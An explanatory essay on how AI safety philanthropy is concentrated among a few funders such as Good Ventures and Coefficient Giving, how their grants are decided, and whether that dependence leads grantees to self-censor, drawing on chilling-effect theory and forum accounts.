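# Funder power and self-censorship among AI safety grantees

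## Who pays for AI safety work and how grants are decided

AI safety is work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. People do this work at nonprofit research labs, universities, think tanks, training programs, government institutes and the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

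Outside companies and governments, much AI safety work depends on grants, and a handful of donors supply most of the money. Some researchers say this makes them reluctant to publicly criticize the donors, their strategy, or the AI companies they have ties to. Others think this concern is overblown. To judge it, it helps to know who the donors are and who can reject a grant in practice.

### The funders

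The largest source of money for AI safety work is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. The couple started it in 2011 and, according to their account in *Our Story*, have since given away more than $5 billion through it, to causes including malaria, lead poisoning, pandemics and AI. *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's write-up of a conversation with Tuna, mentions that the foundation has no staff of its own, which is unusual for one of its size.

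The staff work at Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and Tuna co-founded. It grew out of Good Ventures' early partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy evaluates applicants and recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. People in the field often say "Open Phil funded us", which blurs a distinction that used to be a technicality.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. In its press release on the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) described a move from working mainly with one philanthropic partner to supporting several large donors. However, Good Ventures still supplied roughly four-fifths of the money it directed in 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the organization had directed over $1 billion that year across all its causes, including over $200 million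 from donors other than Good Ventures.

The other AI safety funders are much smaller, and they decide in different ways.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which dates from 2019, distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Each round, it recruits part-time "recommenders", who score applicants in software and argue about the scores in meetings, while the funder decides how far to defer to each recommender. In a round in late 2023, the fund also let its funders make final adjustments to the amounts. Three of the twelve recommenders listed in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* chose to stay anonymous, so applicants do not always know who judged them. For 2026, the fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million.

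The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory of funders from around July 2026, it has historically given about $6 million a year and was between leaders in April 2026. It is only partly independent of the bigger funders. *July 2021*, a payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records $675,000 from Tallinn. EA Funds, the fund's parent organization, acknowledges in *Grantmaking approach* that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving heavily influence how it evaluates grants.

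Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give but also runs some funds of its own. It directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025.

The table in the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists about $550 million in AI safety donations for 2025, of which about $400 million, or a little over 70%, went through Coefficient Giving. This share is rough because the compiler calls many of the amounts best guesses, and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another. Coefficient Giving's total also includes money from donors besides Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's own count for 2025, which covers technical safety, security and field-building, is $351 million.

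Coefficient Giving's share of the funding may well fall even as the dollar amount rises, largely because Longview is growing fast and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, has started giving. For 2026, the same table lists Coefficient Giving at about $1 billion of some $1.8 billion. More funding could follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported Berger's projection that AI wealth will add some $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

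### From first contact to payment

A small research group that wants two years of salaries from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, must first get its attention. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself and only occasionally runs open calls. In a May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its AI staff described three routes to a grant. An outside group can submit a proposal, which the investigator will often reshape; an existing grantee can come up for renewal; or the staff can decide that a project should exist and look for a founder. The staff had recently shifted toward the third route and had closed an open call to make time for it. At this stage a grantmaker can turn a group down by not following up, and the group may never learn that it was considered.

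Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the remaining steps. A grantmaker who is interested in a group has a first conversation with it and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, who can end the process there. Some teams skip this step, especially for renewals and for applications to an open call. The investigation that follows usually takes one to three months and about twenty hours of the applicant's time. The investigator asks what the group would do, what could go wrong and how it would use larger or smaller sums, then decides whether to recommend funding. If the investigator decides against it, they can turn the group down without anyone else's approval.

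If the investigator is in favor, a longer write-up goes to the approvers. *Grantmaking Process* lists these as the investigator's manager and senior leadership, but the organization has since loosened the rule. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity work wrote in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from about September 2026, that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator. Certain senior staff also have a small discretionary pool outside the standard approval process. Approval can be very fast, and one $10 million grant, for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, was approved 12 days after the first conversation.

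The donor becomes formally involved only after Coefficient Giving has approved a grant internally. Coefficient Giving generally recommends grants to a partner rather than paying them directly. The partner is either the Good Ventures Foundation or a body such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds charitable money on donors' behalf, and it runs legal checks and makes the final decision. The partner can formally veto a grant, but over 99.5% of those that clear internal approval are funded, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. Coefficient Giving's FAQ for institutional grantees says that if a partner did decline, there would almost always be another way to pay.

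A donor could have strong preferences and still approve nearly every grant, because the 99.5% approval rate counts only grants that the staff had already decided to put forward. If the staff know that a donor will not pay for some kind of work, they have little reason to spend months investigating it for that donor, and a proposal dropped for this reason is not counted.

After a grant is paid, the investigator usually checks in about every six months. As the money runs out, an eligible grantee goes through a new investigation, much like the first but with more attention to what it has achieved. The sums can be large. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. An organization funded this way has to persuade the same funder again every few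 years.

A good group can also go unfunded for mundane reasons. In the discussion under the May 2026 post, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker listed several: the group wants more of its money to come from elsewhere, it could use more money but less productively than the next applicant, it had a grant recently, or it is in the queue and nobody has time to get to it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these reasons from disapproval.

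### A donor with its own restrictions

For most of this history, Good Ventures' power to reject grants hardly mattered. Good Ventures explained on an older version of its website that it relied on research and recommendations from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell instead of full-time staff. One critic of Open Philanthropy, writing online in late 2024, recalled that Good Ventures had almost never rejected a recommendation. The critic also wrote that Open Philanthropy staff were still saying in 2023 that it would be extraordinary for the organization to pass over a grant that most of them rated well above average.

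In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas of work. It said explicitly that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made this decision. Good Ventures' leaders wanted fewer strategies, ones on which they felt "more bought in". Open Philanthropy's chief executive told grantees that its program staff would face more constraints from then on, with a higher bar for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention.

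How much the relationship changed is disputed. The critic thought that Open Philanthropy had become a middleman between grantees and donors, at least in its work on catastrophic risks. In the critic's view, Good Ventures still provided 95% or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so an area that Good Ventures would not fund effectively had no money.

A senior member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff disputed much of this, writing that Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible of the AI donors the team advised. The staff member said that the 95% figure was wrong, including for AI governance, and so was the rosy account of earlier years, because staff had always disagreed about which grants were good enough to fund and had never decided by majority vote. The staff member conceded that a lot had changed and that the other donors declined most of what Open Philanthropy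 sent them, but said grantees often eventually got money from one of them.

The published totals somewhat support the staff member's side of the dispute over the 95% figure. Coefficient Giving put the money from other donors at more than $100 million in 2024. Berger's growth figure for 2025 implies a 2024 total of about $700 million, which would make the outside share about 15%. But the critic wanted to exclude money that those donors would have given anyway, and no public figure shows how much that was. The critic also allowed that the share could be substantially lower than 95% for AI policy. Neither side disputed that Good Ventures was by far the largest donor.

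Open Philanthropy itself described the situation in similar terms in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to new donors published that October, shortly before the renaming. It acknowledged that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that other funders could correct its blind spots. It cited some conservative groups' work on AI policy as an example of worthwhile work that Good Ventures might not want to support. It also said that many of its top grantees wanted no single source to supply more than a minority of their budget.

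The split matters to a grantee considering criticism because there are now two parties to worry about, and they may react differently. The critic's best guess was that Open Philanthropy is happy to work with people who attack it, but that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well affect whether a recommendation succeeds. The critic was already at odds with the organization when making this guess about a donor's future behavior.

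### Where the argument takes place

Most of this dispute happened publicly on two websites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many AI safety funders and grantees come out of it. LessWrong is the home of the rationality community, which overlaps with EA and formed around an interest in thinking more clearly. Its members took up the risks of advanced AI early. They also tend to believe that people should judge an argument apart from its associations and follow it even to embarrassing conclusions, a norm that a donor with a public reputation may not share.

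These communities are small, and funders and grantees argue with each other directly. The forum thread about Good Ventures' 2024 decision drew 143 comments, and Moskovitz spent hours there answering people, some of whom had lost money because of the decision. Open Philanthropy has also directed money to the effective altruism community itself, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

Some people also move between making grants and receiving them. Oliver Habryka was one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers in 2021 and runs Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong. Lightcone has received money on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. In 2026 Habryka announced a new fund, Lightcone Commons, with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others.

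In those threads, grantees and former grantees criticize the field's largest donor by name and at length, sometimes addressing him directly. The threads don't show how many others held back criticism because they were thinking about their next grant renewal, so it is unclear whether depending on so few donors keeps grantees quiet.

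## What a chilling effect is and how it differs from agreement, selection and retaliation

In the 2024 forum thread about Good Ventures' decision, Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He was relying on a critic's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, and he wrote that he hadn't intended the effect and would try to mitigate it. "Chilling effect" can mean that a funder punished a critic, that grantees fear it would, or only that nobody is disagreeing in public, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

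### Chilling effects, self-censorship and preference falsification

The phrase "chilling effect" comes from American free speech law. Paul Freund used it in a 1951 law review article, and the Supreme Court made it prominent over the next two decades. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court worried that Alabama's libel law would lead people to hold back even true criticism of officials for fear that they couldn't prove it in court or afford to try. Under the standard legal definition that grew out of such cases, a chilling effect occurs when someone refrains from saying or doing something lawful because they fear a legal punishment or a privacy harm (Penney 2022, *Understanding Chilling Effects*).

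When people apply the term "chilling effect" to funders, it needs a wider sense that covers the fear of losing a grant. In this sense, a chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful, sincere speech because they expect speaking to harm them in some way, whether or not anyone has threatened them. The idea that no threat is necessary is old. Penney cites the historian Quentin Skinner on seventeenth-century writers who held that people lose some of their liberty just by knowing that they live under someone who could interfere with them at will. A funder that can end a grant without giving a reason has roughly this power, however well it behaves.

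People self-censor under such conditions when they knowingly don't say something they believe and would otherwise say, for fear of the consequences. Some researchers don't require fear. The psychologist Daniel Bar-Tal, whom Penney quotes, counts any intentional and voluntary withholding of information when no formal obstacle prevents sharing it. His definition is broader than the complaint about funders, because it includes a grantee who keeps quiet to spare a colleague's feelings, as nearly everyone does.

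In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, the economist Loury (1994) warned that a group can take a course that many members think unwise but that has become impossible to criticize. Loury assumes that the community shuns people who say certain things, and that the members who most share its values most want to stay in good standing. Listeners can then reasonably infer that anyone who says those things anyway probably doesn't share the community's values, since a loyal member would have had too much to lose. Loyal members foresee this and keep quiet, which leaves the offending remarks to people who really are hostile and makes the inference more accurate. Loury's later essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, treats the problem as a coordination failure, in which everyone might gain if all of them spoke but nobody gains by speaking first.

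If the same thing happens among grantees, the critics outsiders see are unrepresentative. Someone who has given up on a funder can attack it freely, while someone who supports its mission but thinks one program is a mistake has more to lose and probably has better information.

Preference falsification means stating in public a view different from the one held in private because of social or material pressure. Timur Kuran, an economist and political scientist, coined the term in 1987 and developed it in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, which defines it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). In an interview for Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), Kuran explained that this is broader than self-censorship because people may join a conversation on the side they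 privately oppose. A grantee who thinks a funder's strategy is wrong is self-censoring if they post nothing, and falsifying a preference if they praise the strategy on the forum.

A count of missing criticism would overlook insincere praise. Penney thinks this omission is a serious gap in the standard account of chilling effects. In his theory, people who are unsure what is safe look for the local norm and conform to it, sometimes by staying silent but more often by saying acceptable things. He also predicts that the effect grows as the threat becomes more personal. The threat to a grantee is very personal, since the investigator who might take offense often knows the grantee by name and may handle the next renewal.

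### Reasons for silence other than fear

Suppose a large funder announces that it will stop funding campaigns for new AI laws and fund work with AI companies instead, and six of its grantees publish nothing about the change.

Of the six, only Mara is self-censoring. She runs a small policy group and thinks the decision is a serious mistake. She has written a post arguing this but hasn't published it, because the funder decides on her renewal in March.

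Tomas runs a lab that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He read the announcement, sincerely agreed with it and went back to work. He wouldn't write a critical post even if his job were completely secure.

Ines agrees too, but that is why she has the grant. The funder wanted someone who believed in working with the companies, and it chose the only one of four candidates who did. Selection like this can leave a funder surrounded by people who share its blind spots. Its grantees may be completely silent without any of them holding anything back, because the candidates who disagreed were turned down. Selection can also encourage preference falsification, if candidates guess what the funder wants to hear and pretend to believe it. A staff member at the largest funder has written that it has funded hundreds of people who disagree with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses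 catastrophic risks at all, so by that account selection there is at least incomplete.

Ravi opposed the funder's view two years ago and changed his mind after long conversations with its staff. If their arguments convinced him, he isn't hiding any disagreement. Outsiders can't easily be sure that the arguments convinced him, and perhaps Ravi can't either, because an argument is easier to accept when one's salary depends on accepting it. But biased beliefs are a different problem from self-censorship, which is a gap between what someone believes and what they say. A funder could have far too much influence on its grantees' opinions without causing any self-censorship.

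Lena thinks the announcement was badly reasoned and insulting to the campaigners. She told the program lead so over coffee and saw no point in embarrassing her in public. This is tact, because Lena would have done the same for a colleague with no money to give. *Self-Censorship and Associational Life in the Liberal Academy*, which draws on Adam Smith, argues that holding back can improve academic discussion as well as harm it. But politeness can also mislead people. On Hidden Brain, Kuran gives the example of a group of friends who sit through a movie that few or none of them wanted to see, because each wanted to seem cooperative.

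Jonas disagrees with the funder and would happily say so, but a proper reply would take him a week and he has a paper due. Lack of time is common in small organizations. But people tend to find time for things they don't dread, so being busy is also an acceptable excuse for someone who is afraid to speak.

Unlike the other five, Mara would publish if her funding were safe whatever she said. Nobody can directly observe what a grantee would do in that case, and frightened people may not admit to being frightened, so researchers who study sensitive opinions use special survey techniques. Without such techniques, the six grantees look the same, and their silence is poor evidence of a chilling effect. Complaints can also be poor evidence because, as Loury points out, some people who complain of a stifled debate are really lamenting that their views are unpopular.

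### Chilling without retaliation, and the reverse

Retaliation means that a funder reduces or refuses support because the grantee criticized it. A chilling effect can occur without retaliation. Traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately after the press revealed the US National Security Agency's online surveillance in June 2013. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, point out that people had learned of more surveillance, but the government's tolerance and penalties had not changed.

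They use the case to illustrate a mathematical model. An authority that dislikes dissent decides how much of it to tolerate, how severely to punish anything beyond that and how closely to watch people. Those people differ in how bold they are and how much they want to dissent, and each chooses how much to dissent by weighing the value of speaking freely against the expected punishment. Compliant people only want to say what the authority tolerates. Others would like to say more but hold back, and defiant people say what they want and risk the punishment.

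When every offense carries the same penalty, a person can be defiant only if their boldness exceeds *S* / (1 − *T*), where *S* is the severity of the penalty and *T* is the authority's tolerance on a scale from 0 to 1. At a severity of 1 and a tolerance of 0.2, the threshold is 1.25. If the penalty instead grows with the offense and the authority misses some of what people say, people with moderate complaints may voice them in full while people with stronger complaints soften theirs. A steady supply of mild criticism from grantees is therefore compatible with a good deal of self-censorship.

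Daymude and colleagues also show that an authority can silence any population if it tolerates no dissent, detects all of it and threatens a penalty large enough to deter even the boldest. Since nobody speaks, it never has to punish anyone. This requires everyone to believe the threat, and it describes an authority that wants silence, whereas a funder may sincerely want criticism. But when grantees weigh whether to speak, their decision depends on what they expect the funder to do. The model's results for individuals hold even if those individuals can only roughly estimate the authority's policy.

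A funder's clean record is weak evidence that its grantees feel free to speak, because it can only retaliate against people who criticize it. If a funder dropped 5% of its critics, about 14 grantees would have to speak out before at least one case of retaliation became more likely than not, and that many might not speak out if they are afraid. One visible case can also keep people quiet for a long time. Kuran described how the East German secret service demoted a high-ranking official to doorman, so that his former colleagues saw him every day as they came to work.

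Retaliation can also occur without a chilling effect. Suppose a program officer resents a grantee's critical post, scores the grantee's renewal application lower, and blames a tight budget. If the grantee believes the explanation and nobody else hears what happened, everyone goes on criticizing as before. Criticism also continues if the punishment is public but the other critics are defiant.

Selection and retaliation are harder to tell apart when a funder reads a grantee's public criticism of its strategy, concludes that the grantee has poor judgment and declines to renew the grant. The funder is selecting for agreement if it would have done the same after hearing the view in private, and retaliating if it declined because the criticism was public. A grantee deciding whether to publish may not care much about the difference, since it would lose the funding in both cases.

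### What criticism costs a grantee

In a simple model, a grantee speaks if *B* > *p* × *L*, where *B* is the benefit of speaking, *L* is the amount of money at stake, and *p* is how much the grantee thinks speaking adds to the chance of losing it. If a grantee expects a 30% chance of losing its grant anyway and a 35% chance after a critical post, *p* is 5%. Because *p* is the grantee's own estimate, a grantee that wrongly expects the funder to punish criticism may still keep quiet.

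Take an organization with a $2 million budget, 80% of which, or $1.6 million, comes from the funders it is thinking of criticizing.

| Source of the $1.6 million | Money at stake (*L*) | Expected loss if *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | $1,600,000 | $80,000 |
| Five independent funders with equal shares, one of which it criticizes | $320,000 | $16,000 |
| Five funders that share opinions and act together | $1,600,000 | $80,000 |

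With one funder, the organization keeps quiet unless speaking is worth more than $80,000 to it. With five independent funders, that threshold falls to $16,000, but it returns to $80,000 if the funders share opinions and drop critics together. If the other four would act together and had a 50% chance of following the first, the expected loss would be $48,000.

Having several independent funders also helps less when they share the same views. If an organization criticizes a strategy that all five funders support, it has a 5% chance of losing each one. Its expected loss is again $80,000, although it is very unlikely to lose all five at once.

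The expected loss can understate what a director fears. Losing $320,000 probably means layoffs, while losing $1.6 million may mean closing, and a director might give up much more than $80,000 to avoid a 5% chance of that loss. The expected loss can also be too high if *L* includes money that the organization could replace. If another donor would cover half the gap, the $80,000 falls to $40,000.

Many grantees cap any one donor's share of their budget, which also lowers the expected cost of criticizing a funder. If the organization in the example took just under half its budget from its largest funder, its expected loss from criticizing that funder would be just under $50,000. Coefficient Giving notes that such limits can create an implicit match, where each dollar from another funder lets the grantee accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Presumably, a grantee that loses another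 donor may also have to turn down Good Ventures money to stay within its limit.

*B* is harder to estimate. Speaking may change the funder's mind or earn the grantee a reputation for candor. It also spares the grantee the discomfort of pretending, which in Kuran's theory grows with the distance between the private view and the public one. But most of the benefit of good criticism goes to other people. Suppose a post has a 2% chance of preventing $10 million in wasted grants. Its expected value to the field is $200,000, but its author might gain only a few thousand dollars of that while facing an expected loss of $80,000. The author therefore has good reason to stay silent, even though the field is worse off as a result.

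### The argument in five premises

Grantees' fear is only one part of the case that funder power harms AI safety. The full argument has five premises, all of which must hold at least to some degree. If each premise were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%.

1. Grantees depend on few funders. Coefficient Giving's large share of AI safety donations describes the field and not the budget of a typical grantee. Accounts showing that most grantees get well under half their money from any one donor would count against this premise. So would a run of organizations that lost their main funder and replaced the money within a few months.

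2. Grantees believe that criticism lowers their chances of funding. A funder can't refute this by promising not to retaliate, because the belief does its work whether or not it is true. Anonymous answers in which grantees put the added risk near zero, or expected criticism to help them, would be much better evidence. The truth of the belief matters more for the remedy. If grantees are mistaken, a funder can point to the critics it has kept funding, but if they are right, it has to change how it makes decisions.

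3. The belief changes what grantees say. Some people expect a penalty and speak anyway. Lawyers have long argued over this step in other settings, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) the US Supreme Court dismissed the chilling effects of government surveillance as "self-inflicted injuries" and too speculative to support a lawsuit. Penney cites several scholars who find the evidence for chilling effects weak, though he thinks newer studies have settled that they exist. Among grantees, the premise would be in trouble if people criticized a funder no more after they stopped needing its money than they had before.

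4. What grantees leave unsaid is valuable. If most of it is mistaken, petty or already familiar to the funder, little is lost, and Penney accepts that some chilling effects are good. People with no stake in the grants could check by reading a sample of the criticism that grantees never published. There is some evidence from elsewhere that the loss can be large. Bocconi University's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* describes a study by Luca Braghieri in which concern about social image made public statements up to 50% less informative. That is an upper figure for political opinions, which may not carry over to technical or strategic criticism. Loury's argument gives another reason to expect a real loss, since it predicts that sympathetic insiders go quiet first.

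5. Nothing else makes up for the loss. Grantees can complain in private or post anonymously, people without grants can make the same points, and a funder can pay outsiders to review its work. If objections regularly reached the funder in these ways and changed its decisions, the argument would fail even if everything else in it were true. Private complaints are only a partial substitute, however. They don't reach other donors, who might have paid for the work that the funder was neglecting, or other grantees, who may each think they are the only one with doubts.

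## What grantees and researchers have said about holding back

Most of the public evidence that AI safety grantees hold back criticism consists of people saying so, usually on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong. The strongest accounts come from named people describing their own experiences. Reports of what colleagues said in private are weaker evidence, and those in which everyone involved is anonymous are weaker still, although people who are afraid have an obvious reason to withhold their names. Few accounts are about AI safety alone. Most concern effective altruism in general or research on existential risks, which are risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

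### "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published the paper "Democratising Risk". They argued that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe methodology. They objected in particular to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which treats the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future as the main thing at stake. They also argued for more democracy.

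Cremer announced the paper on the forum and described how hard it had been to publish. The released version was the 28th. Twenty or more people had reviewed it, about half of them picked because the authors expected them to be skeptical. Many reviewers from the EA community judged the arguments on their merits and improved them. Others accused the authors of lacking rigor or having bad intentions.

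Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that their critique was invalid because the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to stop the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending important funders. They were often senior scholars, and they said privately that criticizing central figures in EA could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." She said that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Many people had also thanked them in private for "standing in the firing line", and some said they had reached the same conclusions independently but asked not to be named.

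Cremer and Kemp witnessed the pressure themselves, but they know about the fear behind it only from what the senior scholars told them. Their account is good evidence that people who rely on these funders believe criticism lowers their chances of funding. It also partly supports the claim that this belief changes what people say. Cremer and Kemp considered anonymity but published under their own names. However, the people who privately agreed with them had not published such criticism, and less persistent writers might have given up long before the twenty-eighth version.

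William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism (EA), replied under the post that it pained him to hear that people had discouraged the authors and that the authors had worried about funding. He said he would be excited to fund in-depth critical work on the ideas of EA and longtermism (roughly, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority), or on their practical implications. He invited proposals and promised to consider them, or pass them to others, by the end of January. The offer is some evidence against the belief that criticism is bad for funding. However, it covered criticism of ideas, so it offered little reassurance to someone who wanted to say that a particular funder was making bad decisions.

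### The "smoking gun" objection

The most detailed reply to Cremer's claims about funding came from a commenter who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for three years and was days away from starting a job at Open Philanthropy. The commenter thought the senior scholars' fears were unwarranted. The Future of Humanity Institute had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of grants from Open Philanthropy, so it seemed inconceivable to the commenter that one paper would end those grants. Kemp's center didn't appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no Open Philanthropy funding to lose.

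The commenter also objected more generally that conversations about funders punishing dissent always seemed to end in "vague accusations without names attached", even when the accuser had left the community and had little to lose. The commenter argued that if things were as bad as people claimed, there should be some conclusive evidence, but had looked for some and found none. Another critic of the movement had reportedly spent months collecting stories of censorship. The only actual incident in the relevant part of the resulting article was a moderator's deletion of a Facebook post in 2013, which the moderator later considered a mistake.

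The commenter acknowledged that they were more trusting than most people and that appalling things might happen out of sight. They had also seen people waste interesting opportunities by worrying too much about possible criticism.

Cremer agreed with much of this. She and Kemp had asked the senior scholars for their evidence and found it unconvincing, and her own dealings with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite of what the scholars feared. But she thought the commenter should have asked about researchers with influence over junior colleagues' funding and positions. Some of them had believed that Open Philanthropy would react badly and had acted on that belief, which could do harm even if Open Philanthropy behaved well.

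The lack of a smoking gun is some evidence against claims of retaliation, since an incriminating email or an angry former employee would probably turn up eventually if a large funder regularly punished its critics. It is much weaker evidence against a chilling effect, which can exist without any punishment. In Cremer's version, a junior researcher may have good reason to be afraid even if the funder is entirely tolerant, because a supervisor trying to protect the institute's next grant would react badly.

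Some reports of fear about losing funding may actually reflect tact or ordinary disagreement. An anonymous commenter suggested that a senior researcher who dislikes a junior colleague's paper might bring up the funders because it is easier than criticizing the colleague. The commenter gave no evidence that this had happened to Cremer and Kemp, and another user condemned the comment as a veiled attack on a named researcher.

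### Other first-hand accounts

A forum user who had written a widely read critique of longtermism reported applying, on a whim, to a central EA organization that called itself longtermist. The organization rejected the application immediately, explaining that the user wasn't bought into longtermism. The user thought this was fair and was grateful for the explanation. They had previously attributed other people's fears about speaking up to social anxiety, but now thought those people were "more correct than I previously thought".

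This case concerns a job rather than a grant, but it is unusually clear evidence because the organization stated its reason. It is evidence of selection, though, since the organization would presumably have made the same decision if it had learned of the view in an interview. It supports the premise that people believe they lose opportunities by criticizing, and suggests that they are sometimes right.

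In March 2025, someone who had worked at charities inside and outside the EA community posted an unfinished essay on how much EA charities defer to their funders. The author had seen one organization change its strategy because of about three sentences of feedback, without even talking to the funder. Two leaders of EA organizations had separately told the author that they had moved heavily toward a funder's position without fully understanding the argument for it. The author had also seen people carry out projects that everyone involved thought were a bad idea, because a funder was keen on them.

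Some of this deference might be sincere. A commenter distinguished charities that change their actions to suit a powerful funder from those that change their beliefs, and noted that people who change their actions may end up changing their beliefs too, to avoid feeling like hypocrites. But people who go ahead with a project they think is bad have not been sincerely persuaded, and this part of the essay supports the premise that dependence on a funder changes what grantees say as well as what they do.

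The essay is also relevant to whether private complaints can make up for missing public ones. The author thought that funders hear too little bad news because grantees want to look successful and don't want to seem to be attacking rivals for the same money. The author believed that senior staff at many animal welfare organizations knew about sexual harassment by certain individuals for several years before the major funders did. Someone who manages a modest portfolio of animal welfare grants backed up part of this, saying it was refreshing that a grantee had recently admitted a program wasn't working, because this happened so rarely.

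Funders who don't hear about failed programs probably don't hear many private objections to their own strategy either. But the author called the essay extremely low-confidence, and most of its examples seem to come from animal advocacy. The author guessed that groups working on catastrophic risks were more willing to pass on information that hurt them.

The head of a charity that got only a minority of its money from EA sources was astonished by the essay. They could hardly think of a time in seven years of running the charity when they had needed to defer to a funder, and said that having a single major funder was rare outside EA. This fits the premise that dependence on few funders is part of the problem, but it is the experience of only one charity with varied income, and that charity was not working on AI.

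### What people report about others

Around January 2023, a member of LessWrong's staff published a post called "Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles". Since moving to Berkeley half a year earlier, the author had repeatedly been surprised to hear that people were reluctant to voice disagreements and concerns. Some of the reluctance was about unpleasant interactions between individuals, but most came from other fears, such as annoying an important funder by criticizing ideas it supported or questioning its honesty.

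The post is second-hand evidence that people keep quiet because they believe voicing criticism would hurt them. Its author wrote from personal experience, not a survey, and gave no names or numbers. But the author had no grievance and thought the fears were exaggerated, so there is little reason to think the post overstates them.

The author spent most of the post arguing that people should speak anyway. The author listed eight possible outcomes, according to whether someone publishes a criticism, whether it is accurate and whether the funder then supports their work. People dread the two in which they publish and lose the money. If the criticism was accurate, the author argued, other people can respond to the funder's bad behavior only if they can see both the criticism and the loss of funding. If it was inaccurate, a funder might fairly take a serious enough error as a sign of bad judgment,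 but the author thought that most good-faith critics who worry about this have impostor syndrome. Even assuming the worst, the author concluded, people should accept the consequences, and others should support those who face them.

The author then described a personal worst case. If everyone who hired or funded people in the field were offended, the author would have to stop working directly on its problems and return to the software industry as an experienced engineer, close to family and friends in Los Angeles. That would be seriously disappointing but not financially disastrous, and the author recognized that many others have no such fallback.

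In the earlier model of a grantee's decision, an engineer with other offers has little at stake, while someone who has spent eight years on AI policy and is in the country on a work visa has a lot. The advice is therefore easiest to follow for people who can earn as much elsewhere, and they may not know the most about a funder's mistakes.

More recent second-hand accounts offer less evidence. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote in June 2025 of "the fear I see in people's eyes" when they consider opposing AI companies. The post is in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (Elmore, 2022), a page of short posts she has kept adding to. She thought people were afraid of losing legitimacy and their place in an inner circle, and wrote that this fear disappointed her, not their having a different strategy. Her post is weak evidence that fear changes what people say, because she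 was inferring other people's motives, and the fear she described was more about status than grants. On LessWrong, another user had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to advocate publicly for AI safety policies, out of fear of how this might affect the AI company Anthropic, and asked whether anyone had specific cases to share.

In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (2025), Habryka's main claim was that Moskovitz's growing concern for his reputation had restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. The hosts described the podcast as pretty one-sided.

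In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, invited people to correct his view that Open Philanthropy had long underestimated how soon powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he wrote that from outside, it looked like the standard pattern of "grantees telling the grantmaker what it wants to hear".

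One exchange in that thread shows how hard such a claim is to test. Yudkowsky suggested that "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, might have produced cautious AI forecasts to suit Open Philanthropy. A respondent pointed out that a report Open Philanthropy had backed in 2020 forecast that a company would spend $1 billion on training a single AI model in 2025, while the superforecasters said in 2022 that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million. If they had wanted to please Open Philanthropy, they should have named much higher figures. Yudkowsky answered that the funder might have signaled that it would welcome disagreement only from people who predicted slower progress and lower risk. That is possible, but if forecasts close to the funder's view and forecasts far below it both count as flattery, very little evidence could count against the theory.

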